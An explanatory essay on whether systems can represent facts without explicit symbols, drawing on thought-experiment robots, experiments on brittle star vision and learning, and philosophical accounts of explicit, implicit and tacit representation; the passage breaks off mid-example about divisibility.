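# Can a system represent something without explicit symbols? Procedural representation, brainless brittle stars and neural networks

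## The question and the ideas it needs

Cognitive scientists explain much of what people and animals do by supposing that something inside them stands for something outside them. For example, a person steps out of the way of a taxi because some state of their visual system stands for the taxi. Such a stand-in is usually called a representation. Neuroscientists use the word for almost any systematic relation between neural activity and the world, while philosophers of mind have argued over it for decades. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) starts from this contrast. Part of the philosophers' argument concerns systems that act as if some fact were true, although nobody can find anything inside them that stands for that fact.

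Two small wheeled robots can illustrate the problem. They are in a tray with a lamp at one end and dark boxes at the other, where they can shelter. Each robot has a light sensor on its left side and another on its right.

The lookup robot stores a short table in memory. One line pairs "shelter" with "dark", and another pairs "charger" with "bright". When the current goal is shelter, a routine looks up "shelter", gets "dark", compares the two sensors and steers toward the side with the lower reading. It stops when both readings are low.

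The wired robot has no memory. Each of its two light sensors feeds the motor of the wheel on the same side, and more light makes that wheel turn faster. If the light is stronger on the left, the left wheel turns faster and the robot veers right, away from the light. In the dark both wheels stop.

The two robots might leave much the same tracks, but does the wired robot represent that shelter is dark? The lookup robot stores that fact almost explicitly, in a table you could print out and read. The wired robot contains sensors, motors and wires, none of which seems to be about shelter. Yet its wiring only works because shelter is dark, and an engineer who believed that shelters were bright would have crossed the wires. So the wired robot contains the fact in some sense, but it is hard to say in what sense, and whether that should also be called representation.

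The same difficulty comes up with the brittle star, a relative of the starfish that has nerves but no brain and, in some species, moves toward dark shelter. It also comes up with artificial neural networks, whose learned connections look, at least superficially, more like the wires than like the table.

### Vehicles, contents and mistakes

A *vehicle* is the physical state or structure that represents something, and its *content* is what it represents. In the lookup robot, the vehicle is a pattern of charge in a memory chip and the content is that shelter is dark. That content could also be written in ink on a card, and the same pattern of charge could mean something else in another machine.

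Not everyone thinks that content needs a vehicle. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes a family of views, associated with the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, on which we ascribe beliefs to a whole agent because of how it behaves, without supposing that each belief corresponds to a physical item inside it. If representation required only this, the wired robot would be an easy case. We could treat it as believing that shelter is dark and see whether that predicts what it does. Shea instead holds that representations are particular physical things whose causal interactions explain behaviour, and that their content is part of the explanation. The wired robot is a hard case for this stronger notion, on which a representation is an internal state or structure that is about something, can be wrong about it, and is useful to the system for that reason.

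A representation can be wrong, and its errors can explain why behaviour fails. For example, cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, fire according to where the rat is. Shea points out that if they misrepresent its location, this explains why the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses its food. This is puzzling because the error depends on where the rat really is, which seems to make no difference to how one cell affects the next.

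The same thing happens on a small scale when mud covers the wired robot's left sensor. The signal on that side drops, the left wheel slows, and the robot turns left even if the lamp is on that side. The natural interpretation is that the low signal means "dark on the left" and is now false. But it could instead mean "dark or muddy on the left", which would make it true. If the signal's content includes every condition that lowers it, it can never be false. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It shows that correlation with the light isn't enough to determine what the signal means, because the signal correlates even better with "dark or muddy".

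One popular way to rule out mud as what the signal represents is to look at how the system uses the signal. On the model that Shea takes from the philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, a representation has a *consumer*, a part of the system that takes the representation as input and responds to it. The representation thereby guides behaviour toward something the consumer has no direct access to. The consumer only has to react in a particular way, as honeybees do when they watch another bee's dance and fly to the nectar. It does not have to understand anything. In the wired robot, the consumers would be the two motors. Turning toward the low signal gets the robot to shelter when the signal goes with darkness but not when it goes with mud, which is a reason to say that the signal is about darkness.

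Tree rings do not meet the requirement. Their number tracks the tree's age, and a forester can count them to learn it. But Martínez (2025) observes in *Mental Representation* that nothing in the tree reads the rings, so they represent nothing to the tree.

### Fixed operations and the states they act on

The lookup robot also needs wiring to fetch the line from the table, compare the sensor readings and drive the wheels. The table contains no instructions for these steps, and adding them would not help, because something would have to read those instructions too. Any system that uses representations must therefore perform some operations without reading instructions for them.

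The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn named this fixed part the *functional architecture*. In *Computation and cognition*, Pylyshyn (1980) separates this architecture, meaning a mind's fixed capacities, from the particular representations and algorithms that the mind uses on specific occasions. He proposed that a function is part of the architecture if it is "cognitively impenetrable", meaning that goals, beliefs and inferences cannot influence it. *Re: Pylyshyn on Cognitive Architecture*, a University of Southampton discussion page, gives the moon illusion as an example. The moon looks bigger near the horizon than high in the sky, even to people who know that its size has not changed, so their knowledge does not influence whatever produces the effect.

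The test distinguishes the two robots. If you change the line in the table to "shelter: bright", the lookup robot heads for the lamp, running the same routine as before. You can't redirect the wired robot by giving it new information, because it has nowhere to store it. You would have to rewire it. So the tendency toward the dark is part of the wired robot's architecture, while in the lookup robot it depends on a stored state.

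I doubt that this test helps much with simple systems, though. It was designed for minds that have beliefs and goals, to identify which functions those can influence. The wired robot has no beliefs, so everything in it counts as architecture by default. Pylyshyn's contrast also involves a philosophical assumption. He separates functions whose explanation requires representations from functions that merely instantiate physical or biological laws. If fixed operations belong to the second group by definition, they cannot carry content, but people who believe in procedural representation claim that they can.

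### What is dark now, and what is dark in general

The wired robot might represent two kinds of thing, which are easy to confuse. One is a passing state of the world, such as "it is darker on the left now". The other is a lasting regularity, such as "shelter is dark" or "dark places are safe".

The difference between the robot's two sensor signals is a decent candidate for a vehicle for the passing state. It varies with the light, it drives the wheels, and mud can make it misleading. One might still think this is too little for representation, but there is at least a specific signal to consider. By contrast, nothing in the robot varies from moment to moment with whether shelter is dark.

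The distinction is clearest in a chess example. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) begins with Dennett's anecdote about a chess program designer who complained of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because one could usually count on chasing that queen around the board, but no item in the rival program had that content. Cummins considers several ways this could happen. In one, a system he calls CHESS executes an instruction to deploy the queen early without ever representing that instruction. He argues that it follows the rule much as a rubber band follows the rule "if pulled, then stretch".

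CHESS does represent the positions of the pieces. Another instruction makes it update a stored record whenever the opponent moves, and later steps use that record. So the same system represents the current position but, according to Cummins, not its own standing policy. This holds even if the program is stored on a disk in readable form, because the software that runs the program reads that file, not CHESS itself. If an engineer built the same instructions into the hardware, there would be no file to read.

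Claims about procedural representation mostly concern standing regularities, and this changes what a mistake would look like. Suppose someone puts traps in the dark boxes and both robots roll into them. If the lookup robot's table also had a line "dark places: safe", that line would now be false, and its falsity would help to explain the accident. The wired robot's passing signals were all correct, since it really was darker on the left, but its construction no longer suits the tray. Much of the dispute about procedural representation is over whether the wired robot is mistaken about dark places or is just a machine in the wrong surroundings.

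One might hope to settle it by measuring information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, lists four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent some feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. "Information" here means mutual information,

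I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X), the entropy of X, is the average surprise in finding out the value of X, and H(X|Y) is the surprise that remains once you know Y. Let X be the difference between the wired robot's two signals and Y the side on which the lamp stands. Knowing Y removes a good deal of the uncertainty about X, so the passing signal meets the condition.

Now let X be the wiring. It never changes over one robot's working life, so H(X) is zero, and so is the mutual information between X and any Y. If this ruled out representation in the wiring, it would also rule it out in the lookup robot's table, where the line "shelter: dark" never changes either unless somebody edits it. The table line carries information only over a wider range of cases, such as all the robots that the engineer might have built for different trays, and over that range the wiring varies with the facts about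 shelter too. Mutual information therefore doesn't distinguish the two robots. They differ in that the lookup robot has a routine that reads the table line and can read other lines in the same way.

### Three questions that sound like one

"Does the wired robot represent that shelter is dark?" can mean at least three things:

- Does anything in the robot represent this at all?
- If so, is the representation explicit, with a vehicle of its own that the robot can read and use?
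- Does the representation belong to a mind, so that the robot thinks or believes that shelter is dark?

These questions are easy to confuse because the answer to each is yes in our most familiar example, a person who can say "shelter is dark" and mean it.

A system that does not represent something explicitly may still represent it. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, compares a calculator that finds its answers in a lookup table with one whose circuits do the sums, which is nearly the same pair as the two robots. The entries in the table are explicit representations. The circuits contain no stored rules of arithmetic, but Spitzer maintains that they represent how to do arithmetic. Cummins looks at a similar case and allows only that the system has "inexplicit information", which it does not represent. Both agree that there is no stored rule, so its absence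 cannot settle their disagreement.

Even if Spitzer is right about the calculator, it is not obvious what this implies about the robot. Representing *how* to reach shelter may differ from representing *that* shelter is dark, and only the second is straightforwardly true or false.

Whether a system has a mind is a further question. Shea sets aside consciousness, beliefs and desires, and works on simpler states such as the rat's firing cells. Yetman holds that representations need not be conscious, and stays neutral on whether those in language models amount to thoughts or beliefs. A robot could therefore have representations without having a mind. Cummins argues that CHESS does not believe its queen rule, because the rule is not available as a premise in reasoning and is not open to correction by evidence. Those are conditions on knowledge and belief, and a state could fail both and still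 be a simpler kind of representation. His denial that the rule is represented therefore has to rest on his other point, that nothing in the system has that content.

A definition of representation can also be too broad. Yetman cites the philosopher William Ramsey, who complains that researchers on neural networks call practically any causal step between input and output a representation. The representational theory of mind then becomes only a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". A definition that includes the wired robot therefore needs a way to exclude the rubber band.

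### Words that change meaning between authors

The terms "implicit", "tacit" and "procedural" have no settled meanings. Dennett sorts representations into explicit ones, implicit ones that follow logically from the explicit ones, and tacit ones built into a system's workings. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Spitzer quotes, imagines a critic who insists that his robots do have representations that are "just implicit", which Dennett would call "tacit". Pylyshyn groups "tacit knowledge" with beliefs and goals, as something that can influence a function, and so contrasts it with the fixed architecture. Many people credit a system with procedural knowledge of the rules it executes, while Cummins keeps the term for rules of action that the system has stored in memory.

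In this report, an *explicit representation* is content carried by a distinct vehicle that the system can read and use. *Implied content* follows from explicit representations, but the system has not derived it. If the lookup robot's memory held "shelter is dark" and "this box is a shelter", then "this box is dark" would be implied content until a routine derived it. *Procedural representation* is content that we attribute to a system because the way it operates embodies that content, without a separate vehicle for it. The wired robot is a candidate for procedural representation, though it may not represent anything at all.

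## What brittle stars can do without a brain

The wired robot is imaginary, and whoever built it would know what each wire does. Brittle stars also head for dark shelter, but biologists are still working out how they manage it. Most of the experiments concern three species that share the reef rubble of the Caribbean: *Ophiocoma wendtii*, *O. pumila* and *O. echinata*. (Newer papers call the first one *Ophiomastix wendtii*.)

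### Five cords and a ring

A brittle star has a flat disc in the middle, with the mouth underneath, and usually five long, jointed arms. Zueva, Khoury and colleagues traced the nerves in two species (*The complex simplicity of the brittle star nervous system*, 2018). A radial nerve cord runs along the underside of each arm. In every segment, the cord swells into a ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells, and sends out smaller nerves to the muscles, spines and tube feet. Where the arm meets the disc, the cord splits in two, and the branches from neighbouring arms fuse into a ring around the mouth.

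A brittle star has no brain in the sense that it has no single organ where signals from the whole body come together. It still has plenty of nerve cells, which pass signals to each other at ordinary synapses. Some have giant fibres, many times thicker than the rest, that carry impulses through the whole nervous system.

Zoologists disagree about whether this system has a centre. Zueva and colleagues call the cords and the ring a central nervous system and describe the arms as "centrally controlled". *Non-centralized and functionally localized nervous system of ophiuroids* (2017; ophiuroids are brittle stars) takes the opposite view, that no part of the system seems to rank above the others in the way that a vertebrate's cerebrum ranks above its reflexes.

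This dispute is partly about words and partly about what the ring does. An anatomist can call the cords central because smaller nerves branch off from them, whether or not any part of them controls the animal. In the experiments of *Non-centralized and functionally localized nervous system of ophiuroids*, numbing the ring with an anaesthetic completely stopped the animals from setting off, but a single arm could still start moving by itself, for example to bring in food. The ring is therefore necessary for starting to walk, but the experiments don't show whether it sends commands or only carries signals between the arms, because an anaesthetic would stop both.

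*A brittle star-like robot capable of immediately adapting to unexpected physical damage* describes each arm as communicating with its two neighbours through the nerve ring. Julia Notar, a biologist who has trained brittle stars, told Neuroscience News in *Brainless Brittle Stars Learn by Association* that the nerve cords can act independently: "It's like instead of a boss, there's a committee." For now, this seems a better description than central control. Zueva and colleagues link how well the arms work together to central control, but arms that only exchanged signals with their neighbours might also work together that well.

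### How an arm comes to lead

Henry Astley, a biologist then at Brown University, measured how brittle stars coordinate their arms in *Getting around when you're round* (2012). According to Live Science's *Brittle Stars Move Like Humans*, he filmed 13 *O. echinata* from Belize crawling around an inflatable pool. About three-quarters of the time, one arm pointed in the direction of travel while the arms on either side of it made large, coordinated strokes. Otherwise the animals moved "backward", with one arm trailing and the other four making the large movements.

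Unlike a person, a brittle star can change direction without turning its body, because any of its arms can serve as the front (Brown University, 2012). It switches to a new leading arm, which Goharimanesh and Adriaens note lets it react easily to something on a different side. The other arms change roles too, so an arm that rows at the front on one trip may be a hind limb on the next.

Astley did not establish what selects the leading arm, though he suggested that it might depend on how strongly each arm is stimulated. Since the body stays the same, something else in the animal must differ between trips led by different arms.

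### The crystals that were probably not lenses

Biologists first became interested in *O. wendtii* because it changes from dark brown by day to pale grey with dark bands at night, and because it prefers shade even to moonlight. The hard plates on its arms are made of calcite, a crystalline mineral, and have thousands of regular bumps, each 30 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre across.

In 2001 Aizenberg and colleagues argued in *Nature* that the bumps were lenses, which focused light onto nerve bundles underneath. The pigment cells that change the animal's colour would act as pupils. Other researchers suggested that the whole upper surface worked like an insect's compound eye. Engineers then tried to copy the lenses, palaeontologists looked for them in fossils, and the philosopher Karen Barad used them in an argument against representation.

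But nobody had found the cells that were supposed to detect the light. Sumner-Rooney, Rahman and colleagues (2018), in *Whole-body photoreceptor networks are independent of 'lenses' in brittle stars*, looked for them in all three Caribbean species. They treated arm tissue with antibodies that bind to opsins, the light-absorbing proteins of animal photoreceptors, and scanned intact arms with X-rays.

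The light-sensitive cells were in the wrong place for the lens theory. They sat between the bumps, close to the surface, and none were at the points where the bumps would focus light. The nerve bundles that were supposed to be the detectors ran past the bumps toward these cells.

Another problem was that earlier researchers had examined plates after stripping off the soft tissue with chemicals. In an intact arm, skin covers the bumps, and the pigment cells hide them completely when they expand, leaving no opening that could work as a pupil. The bumps also occur on the underside of the arms, where there is little to see. An average *O. wendtii* must have more than 300,000 of them, but the team found no concentrated area of nerve tissue that could combine so many signals into a picture.

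Sumner-Rooney and colleagues could not rule out that their antibodies had missed other light-sensitive cells beneath the bumps, but the cells they identified were the only candidates found in over 30 years. Recent work on a relative of the brittle star gives some indirect support to their choice. *A Pentaradial and Bilateral Combined Photoreception System in the Sea Cucumber* (2026) attributes the sea cucumber's responses to light to a single opsin from the same family as the one in the brittle star's cells.

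The supposed lenses probably aren't lenses, but *O. wendtii* has light sensors over almost its whole body. In 2018 the team concluded that these sensors gave it a keen sense of where light was coming from, but stopped short of calling this vision. Two years later, they concluded that it was vision.

### Seeing a bar or following the light

They had good reason to be cautious. If an animal in a round arena with white walls and a single black bar walks to the bar, it may have seen it. But less light comes from that side, so the animal could also have got there by heading for the dimmer side, as the wired robot does. Petie, Garm and Hall (2016), in *Crown-of-thorns starfish have true image forming vision*, make this objection to older experiments in which sea urchins approached black circles on a light background.

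The solution is a bar that doesn't make its side of the arena any darker. In 2020 Sumner-Rooney, Kirwan and colleagues, in *Extraocular vision in a brittle star is mediated by chromatophore movement*, used a black bar with a white strip on each side, half as wide as the bar, and made the rest of the wall grey. To see why this works, say that the white reflects 80 percent of the light, the black 2 percent and the grey 41 percent. The black and white areas are equal, so the pattern as a whole reflects

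(80 + 2) / 2 = 41 percent,

which is as much as the same stretch of plain wall. A sensor that takes in the whole pattern at once gets the same reading from it as from the grey. If each of the wired robot's sensors takes in half the arena, the robot has nothing to steer by. Only a sensor with a field of view narrow enough to pick out the black part gets a lower reading.

Biologists call the ability to pick out objects in this way *spatial vision*. It doesn't require eyes or, in principle, much processing. A robot could pass the test with a ring of narrow-angle light sensors and wiring that made it roll toward whichever sensor gave the lowest reading.

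The team put each animal in the centre of the arena, which was 60 centimetres across, and recorded where its disc first touched the wall. Besides the plain black bar and the black-and-white pattern, they used a graded pattern, with a dark middle that shaded into lighter flanks and then grey. All three spanned 50 degrees of the wall. The table also includes later tests on *O. wendtii* in its pale night-time state.

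| Animals | Pattern | Number tested | Did they head for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *O. wendtii*, day | plain black bar | 40 | yes |
| *O. wendtii*, day | black and white on grey | 52 | yes |
| *O. wendtii*, day | graded | 44 | yes |
| *O. pumila*, day | plain black bar | 40 | no |
| *O. pumila*, day | black and white on grey | 48 | no |
| *O. pumila*, day | graded | 44 | no |
| *O. wendtii*, night | plain black bar | 44 | no |
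| *O. wendtii*, night | black and white on grey | 38 | no |
| *O. wendtii*, night, under bright lamps | black and white on grey | 50 | no |
| *O. wendtii*, day, after being kept dark | black and white on grey | 39 | no |

*O. pumila* is an imperfect comparison because it may have no interest in walking to large dark objects. It has a similar network of light sensors and dislikes light just as much, since all 40 animals in a separate test chose the shaded half of a tank. But it also failed to find the plain black bar, which doesn't require spatial vision. When exposed on the reef by day, it buries itself or squeezes into a small crevice nearby, while *O. wendtii* runs for cover.

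The night-time results are more informative because they come from the same species. Although *O. wendtii* failed at night, it still seemed to want shelter, since 27 of 28 animals chose shade when they had to pick between a light and a dark half. Bright lamps did not help, so dim light probably did not cause the failure. The body clock probably did not cause it either, because artificially dark-adapted animals also failed in daylight. The pigment cells had contracted in all the failures.

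Sumner-Rooney and colleagues think that the expanded pigment cells block light from the side. They tested this on a computer reconstruction of eight light-sensitive cells. A cell's effective field of view was about 31 degrees with pigment around it and about 54 degrees without. This would explain the results well, but the team had to draw the pigment into the model by hand, based on slices of real tissue. Also, none of the experiments changed only the pigment, and an animal that has adapted to the dark may differ in other ways. *O. pumila* has no such pigment cells, which fits the explanation but, for the reason above, adds little support.

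### How much they see

Sumner-Rooney, Kirwan and colleagues (2021), in *Run and hide*, then measured how coarse this vision is. They varied the width of the black-and-white pattern from 20 to 70 degrees and tested 40 to 52 animals at each width. The animals headed for patterns of 50 degrees or more, but narrower ones had no clear effect on their direction. The black part of a 50-degree pattern is about 13 centimetres wide, seen from 30 centimetres away, so this is very poor eyesight by human standards.

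The limit is also fairly uncertain. Under the team's statistical model, there is only a 50 percent chance that it lies between 41 and 63 degrees. "Headed for" describes a tendency of the group. At 50 degrees, another model assigned 73 percent of the animals to the cluster that went toward the pattern.

They need strong contrast too. The usual measure is

C = (I_max − I_min) / (I_max + I_min),

where I_max and I_min are the brightness of the light and dark parts. Reflectances of 80 and 2 percent give a contrast of 0.95, which is what the main experiments used. At 0.1, which corresponds to roughly 45 and 37 percent, the animals showed no sign of heading for a 60-degree pattern, and neither did they at 0.05. The team tested nothing between 0.1 and 0.95, so the threshold could be almost anywhere in that range.

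*O. wendtii* may see bars smaller than 50 degrees and ignore them, because this kind of experiment measures only what the animals act on. They reached the wall faster with patterns of 30 and 40 degrees than with a plain grey wall, even though they didn't head for these patterns. A small dark patch may be too small or too far away to be useful as shelter. However, the estimated field of view of the animals' sensors is about right for a visual limit of 50 degrees.

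The brittle stars that the team tracked in detail walked almost straight and rarely changed direction after the first few centimetres, so they seem to settle on a direction early. The bar stayed in view the whole time, so their straight paths don't show that they remembered where it was.

Brittle stars also use light sensing to avoid being eaten. Sumner-Rooney and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which a researcher put brittle stars on an open reef floor and saw 27 attacks on four of them within three minutes. To test for a defence, they placed 14 animals one at a time under a screen. A black circle on the screen grew from 10 to 70 degrees in half a second, like a fish diving at the animal. Four minutes later, a circle of constant size passed overhead.

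Five observers then watched the videos without seeing the screen. They reported a reaction to 67 percent of the looming circles and 50 percent of the passing ones, but also to 35 percent of the blank screens. The reactions were slight, a jerk of the arms or some raised spines, and evidently hard to tell from ordinary fidgeting. The team's model still supported a real response to both circles. That response may not involve spatial vision, though, because a large shadow dims the light for many sensors at once. The animals may also have been responding only to something dark appearing above them, not to its movement.

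### Animals with an arm missing

The way brittle stars walk may help explain how signals from thousands of scattered sensors steer five arms. In the 2020 videos, *O. wendtii* usually walked with two arms in front, and *O. pumila* with one. Sumner-Rooney and colleagues suggested that *O. wendtii* compares the signals from its two leading arms, much as the wired robot compares two sensors. But the evidence that animals walking with two arms in front were better at finding the pattern was weak (p = 0.067). The team also considered whether a moving animal might detect flicker as its sensors sweep past the edges of objects.

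If the animals compare neighbouring arms, losing one might make them worse at finding the bar. The 2021 experiments included 29 animals that had shed an arm. As a group, they did not head for a 60-degree pattern that intact animals could find. But they also tended to walk with the gap behind them, regardless of what was on the wall. This tendency would lead an animal away from the pattern if its gap faced the pattern at the start, and four of the five animals in that position went the wrong way. When Sumner-Rooney and colleagues excluded those five, they found that the other 24 tended to head towards the pattern.

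This suggests that a missing arm affects which way the animals walk more than what they can see. The evidence is weak, though, because the group was small and a model with no preferred direction fitted the 24 nearly as well. Clark and colleagues (2018) found something similar in *The function of the ophiuroid nerve ring* when they cut the nerve ring of another species to isolate one arm. The animals then moved in three ways, and in two of them the isolated arm trailed. Sumner-Rooney and colleagues propose a better test, using animals that have lost the arms on both sides of a single intact one and pointing that arm at the pattern. If the animals still find the pattern, they don't need to compare neighbouring arms.

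Brittle stars are often missing arms. In one sample of wild *O. wendtii*, 29.5 percent were regrowing at least one. Clark, Kanauchi and colleagues report in *Insights into the Control Setup underlying the Resilient Decentralized Locomotion* that brittle stars move almost as well while a lost arm regrows. Whatever coordinates the arms must therefore be able to work with four or fewer.

### Learning that darkness means food

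As far as anyone knows, all the behaviour described so far could come from fixed connections. In *Learning without a brain*, Notar, Go and Johnsen (2023) tested whether brittle stars can also change their behaviour through experience. They used classical conditioning, the method Pavlov used to train dogs to salivate at the sound of a bell.

Sixteen *O. echinata* lived in separate tanks, where they spent most of their time hiding behind the filters. Eight of them received a piece of shrimp, placed just out of reach, during 30 minutes of darkness. The other eight got the same amount of shrimp and darkness, but their food came hours after the dark period, with the lights on. According to The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn*, Notar varied the feeding times so that the animals could not rely on the time of day.

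Before training, the animals stayed hidden when the lights went down. After about two weeks, those that Notar fed in the dark began to crawl around soon after the lights dimmed, before there was any shrimp to smell. They continued to do this when she delivered the food later and later in the dark period. In dark periods without food, trained animals emerged 109 times and controls 22 times.

That is a large difference, but it comes from only eight trained animals, each of which could emerge many times. Notar's dissertation, *Vision and Light-Guided Behavior in Sea Urchins and Brittle Stars* (2022), reports that the animals varied considerably in how quickly they learned the behavior and how often they showed it. The experiment lasted ten months. Duke Today's *Brittle Stars Can Learn Just Fine* (2023) adds that the trained animals still responded after a 13-day break from training. Its wording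 is ambiguous about whether the lights kept dimming during the break, so the response may have persisted through repeated dimming without food or only through the passing of time.

Neither darkness nor shrimp is enough by itself to bring the animals out, since the control group had both. But the controls might also have learned that darkness means no food for hours, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups. The trained animals' behaviour before training is a useful second baseline, because they did not come out in the dark then either.

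Another doubt is that the signal was darkness, and brittle stars of this kind naturally hide by day and come out at night. The training may have strengthened this tendency rather than created a new link. Learning to come out for bright light would be stronger evidence. Claims of conditioning in simple animals also need replication. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* (2026) describes attempts to condition flatworms with both historical and modern methods. One attempt paired faint ultraviolet light with a shock for 18 worms, which became no more likely to respond to the light over five rounds of training. This doesn't count directly against the brittle star result, and box jellyfish, which also lack a brain, can learn. But the brittle star result comes from only 16 animals in one laboratory.

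If the result holds up, brittle stars differ from the wired robot, whose behavior changes only if somebody rewires it. Experience changed how the trained brittle stars responded, so something inside them must have changed and stayed that way between meals. It could be a distinct state that stands for the link between darkness and food, or a shift in the strength of many connections, which would be more like the animal rewiring itself. Notar told Duke Today that people ask her all the time how brittle stars do it, and that nobody knows yet.

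## What makes a representation explicit

Training changed something inside the brittle stars that learned to come out in the dark. The change is an explicit representation only if it has a vehicle of its own that the animal can read and use. This is easy to check in a table you can print out but much harder in a nervous system, partly because it isn't obvious what counts as a vehicle of its own, or as reading.

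### Dennett's three kinds

Most discussions start from Daniel Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983). It contains a definition that Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, quotes in full. According to Dennett, a system represents information explicitly if and only if:

- it contains a physically structured object in a "functionally relevant place";
- the object is a formula, a string or some other token from a system of elements that have an interpretation;
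- the system has some mechanism for reading the object.

The line "shelter: dark" in the lookup robot's table meets all three conditions. It is a pattern of charge in the memory that the steering routine uses. It belongs to a code that also has a pattern for "bright", so the slot could have held something else, and the steering routine reads the line.

Suppose the manufacturer had stamped SHELTER IS DARK on the underside of the wired robot. The sentence is explicit for a mechanic who turns the robot over, but not for the robot, because nothing in the robot reads it and it can't affect the wheels from there.

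Dennett's second kind of representation, "implicit" representation, is content implied by what a system stores, and it can include much that the system is unable to work out. The rules of chess and the starting position imply which first moves are best, but a program that stores both may play for years without working out those moves. In *On Being Inexplicit*, Chandler (2000) therefore uses a separate term, "potentially explicit", for what a system could derive.

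Chandler also doubts that implied content explains anything until someone derives it. In one of Dennett's examples, four people have different information, but each person's information implies that there was a murder in Trafalgar Square. We can predict that all four will say yes if asked whether there was one. Chandler replies that they answer alike because each can derive the answer when prompted. If so, the derivation explains their behaviour, and the mere fact that one sentence follows from others does not.

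The third kind, "tacit" representation, matters most for the wired robot. Tacit content has no token in the system and does not follow from any tokens, but it is still supposed to help explain what the system does. Dennett illustrated it with examples such as the pocket calculator, and admitted he had given the term only an "impressionistic, ostensive definition". In practice, people tend to call content tacit when a system seems to have it and the other two labels don't fit. Any change to the definition of "explicit" therefore also changes what counts as tacit.

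### Explicit without words, awareness or a fixed place

Spitzer counts a drawing of a cat on a bicycle as an explicit representation, although Dennett's talk of formulas and strings makes such representations sound like sentences. Words are sometimes the worse choice, since someone who hears a twig snap behind them can point to the spot more exactly than they could describe it.

Explicit representations don't have to be conscious either. A calculator that works out 3 × 4 + 5 holds the interim result 12 explicitly, although it is presumably not aware of anything. People can represent things explicitly but unconsciously too. Dienes and Perner note in *The Many Problems of Representation* that if a screen shows someone the word "butter" very briefly, they may form an active representation of butter without representing that this is the word in front of them. Psychologists often call knowledge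 explicit when a person can report it. Steiner points out that being able to report something concerns the person's attitude to the content and doesn't show how it is stored.

Explicit representation also doesn't require a fixed place for each content. A calculator shows each digit with up to seven bars. A 3 uses five of them, an 8 uses all seven, and no bar means anything by itself. The vehicle of the representation is the whole pattern of bars, so the display clearly represents 3 when a 3 is showing, even though no particular part of it stands for 3.

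Steiner's definition of explicit representation requires a distinct physical structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying the content. He thinks explicit representation in the brain works roughly this way. The structure can be spread over many neurons, and each neuron can be part of many other structures at other times or even at the same time. Steiner excludes only complete overlap, where exactly the same active parts carry two contents at once, because then nothing distinguishes one structure from the other.

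Complete overlap may sound exotic, but it is how neural networks store most of what they learn. Take a single unit that multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. We want it to answer 5 when the inputs are (1, 1), and 1 when they are (1, −1). Weights of 3 and 2 do the job:

3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5

3 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 1

Each answer depends on both weights, and neither weight is equal to either answer. Steiner concludes that such weights do not represent anything explicitly, though they affect what the network does. Chandler reports that many people want to exclude connection weights from the definition because the network can't judge the information in them to be true or use it in further reasoning.

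### A gauge and a map

A fuel gauge also fits Dennett's definition fairly well. The needle is the physical object, its possible positions are the elements, and the driver reads it. But the needle expresses only part of the message, because its position varies with how much is in the tank and not with what is in it. Dienes and Perner make the same point about the honeybee's dance. The dance varies with the direction and distance of the nectar, so it represents these explicitly, but no feature of the dance stands for nectar. They call the nectar an implicit part of the content. Dennett's sense of "implicit" is different, because "nectar" does not follow logically from a direction and a distance.

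The signal from one of the wired robot's light sensors is much like the needle. Whether it is explicit depends on whether a motor that speeds up in response to the signal counts as reading it. Dennett's condition requires only a mechanism "of some sort", which might include the motor. If so, the wired robot explicitly represents how bright it is on each side.

A map causes more trouble. Suppose it shows 20 towns. There are

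20 × 19 / 2 = 190

pairs of towns, and the map fixes the distance between the towns in every pair, although it has no mark for any of these distances. A table printed in the corner could list all 190. On a strict reading of Dennett's definition, the distances are explicit in the table and only implied by the map. But someone with a ruler can get any distance from the map with one measurement, perhaps sooner than they could find the right entry in the table. If we want to know what information the traveller can use, the difference between the two hardly matters.

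### Explicit means cheap to use

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh thought that cases like this show a mistake in how we judge explicitness. We use the written word as our model, and Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, lists four properties that make words on a page seem explicit. A word has a definite location, it can be moved to another context without losing its meaning, its meaning is determinate, and people who know the language can grasp that meaning directly, without translation.

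On a written page, the four usually occur together, so we rarely ask which of them matters. But nobody looks at the tokens inside a brain or a computer the way we look at a page, so it doesn't help the system if we can spot them easily. The system benefits from being able to get at the information quickly, and Kirsh concluded that explicitness has "more to do with what is present in a process sense" than with structure.

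He has illustrated this with the number 5. The numeral "5" and the expression "the fifth root of 3125" both refer to it, and both are clear, well-formed notation. But most people have to work out which number the second one means, so for them it encodes 5 less explicitly. Someone who has memorised the powers of 5 knows the answer at once, so for that person the difference almost disappears.

Steiner gives the four conditions that Kirsh proposed in place of the properties of words:

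- The system can easily separate the vehicles from one another.
- It is trivial to identify which symbol each one is and what it means.
- The system can read the symbol in constant time, and the symbol fits within the attention span of whatever operates on it.
- The information that the symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes that it sets off in constant time.

In computer science, an operation takes constant time if there is a fixed limit on the number of steps, however large the input gets. Checking whether a decimal number is even takes constant time, because you only have to look at the last digit, whether the number has two digits or a million. Finding a name in an unsorted list does not take constant time, because a longer list can take longer to search.

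### Where is the 3 in 12?

The number 12 is divisible by 3. Whether this fact is explicit depends on how someone writes the number down and who reads it.

In ordinary decimal notation, a common test is to add up the digits and see whether 3 divides the sum. It works because 10 is one more than a multiple of 3:

12 = 1 × 10 + 2 = 1 × 9 + (1 + 2)

12 is 9 + 1 + 2, and 9 is divisible by 3, so 12 is divisible by 3 if 1 + 2 is. Adding the digits of 12 takes one addition, but a number with a thousand digits takes 999, so the test does not run in constant time. Most people don't need the test for 12, because they remember that 12 is in the three times table.

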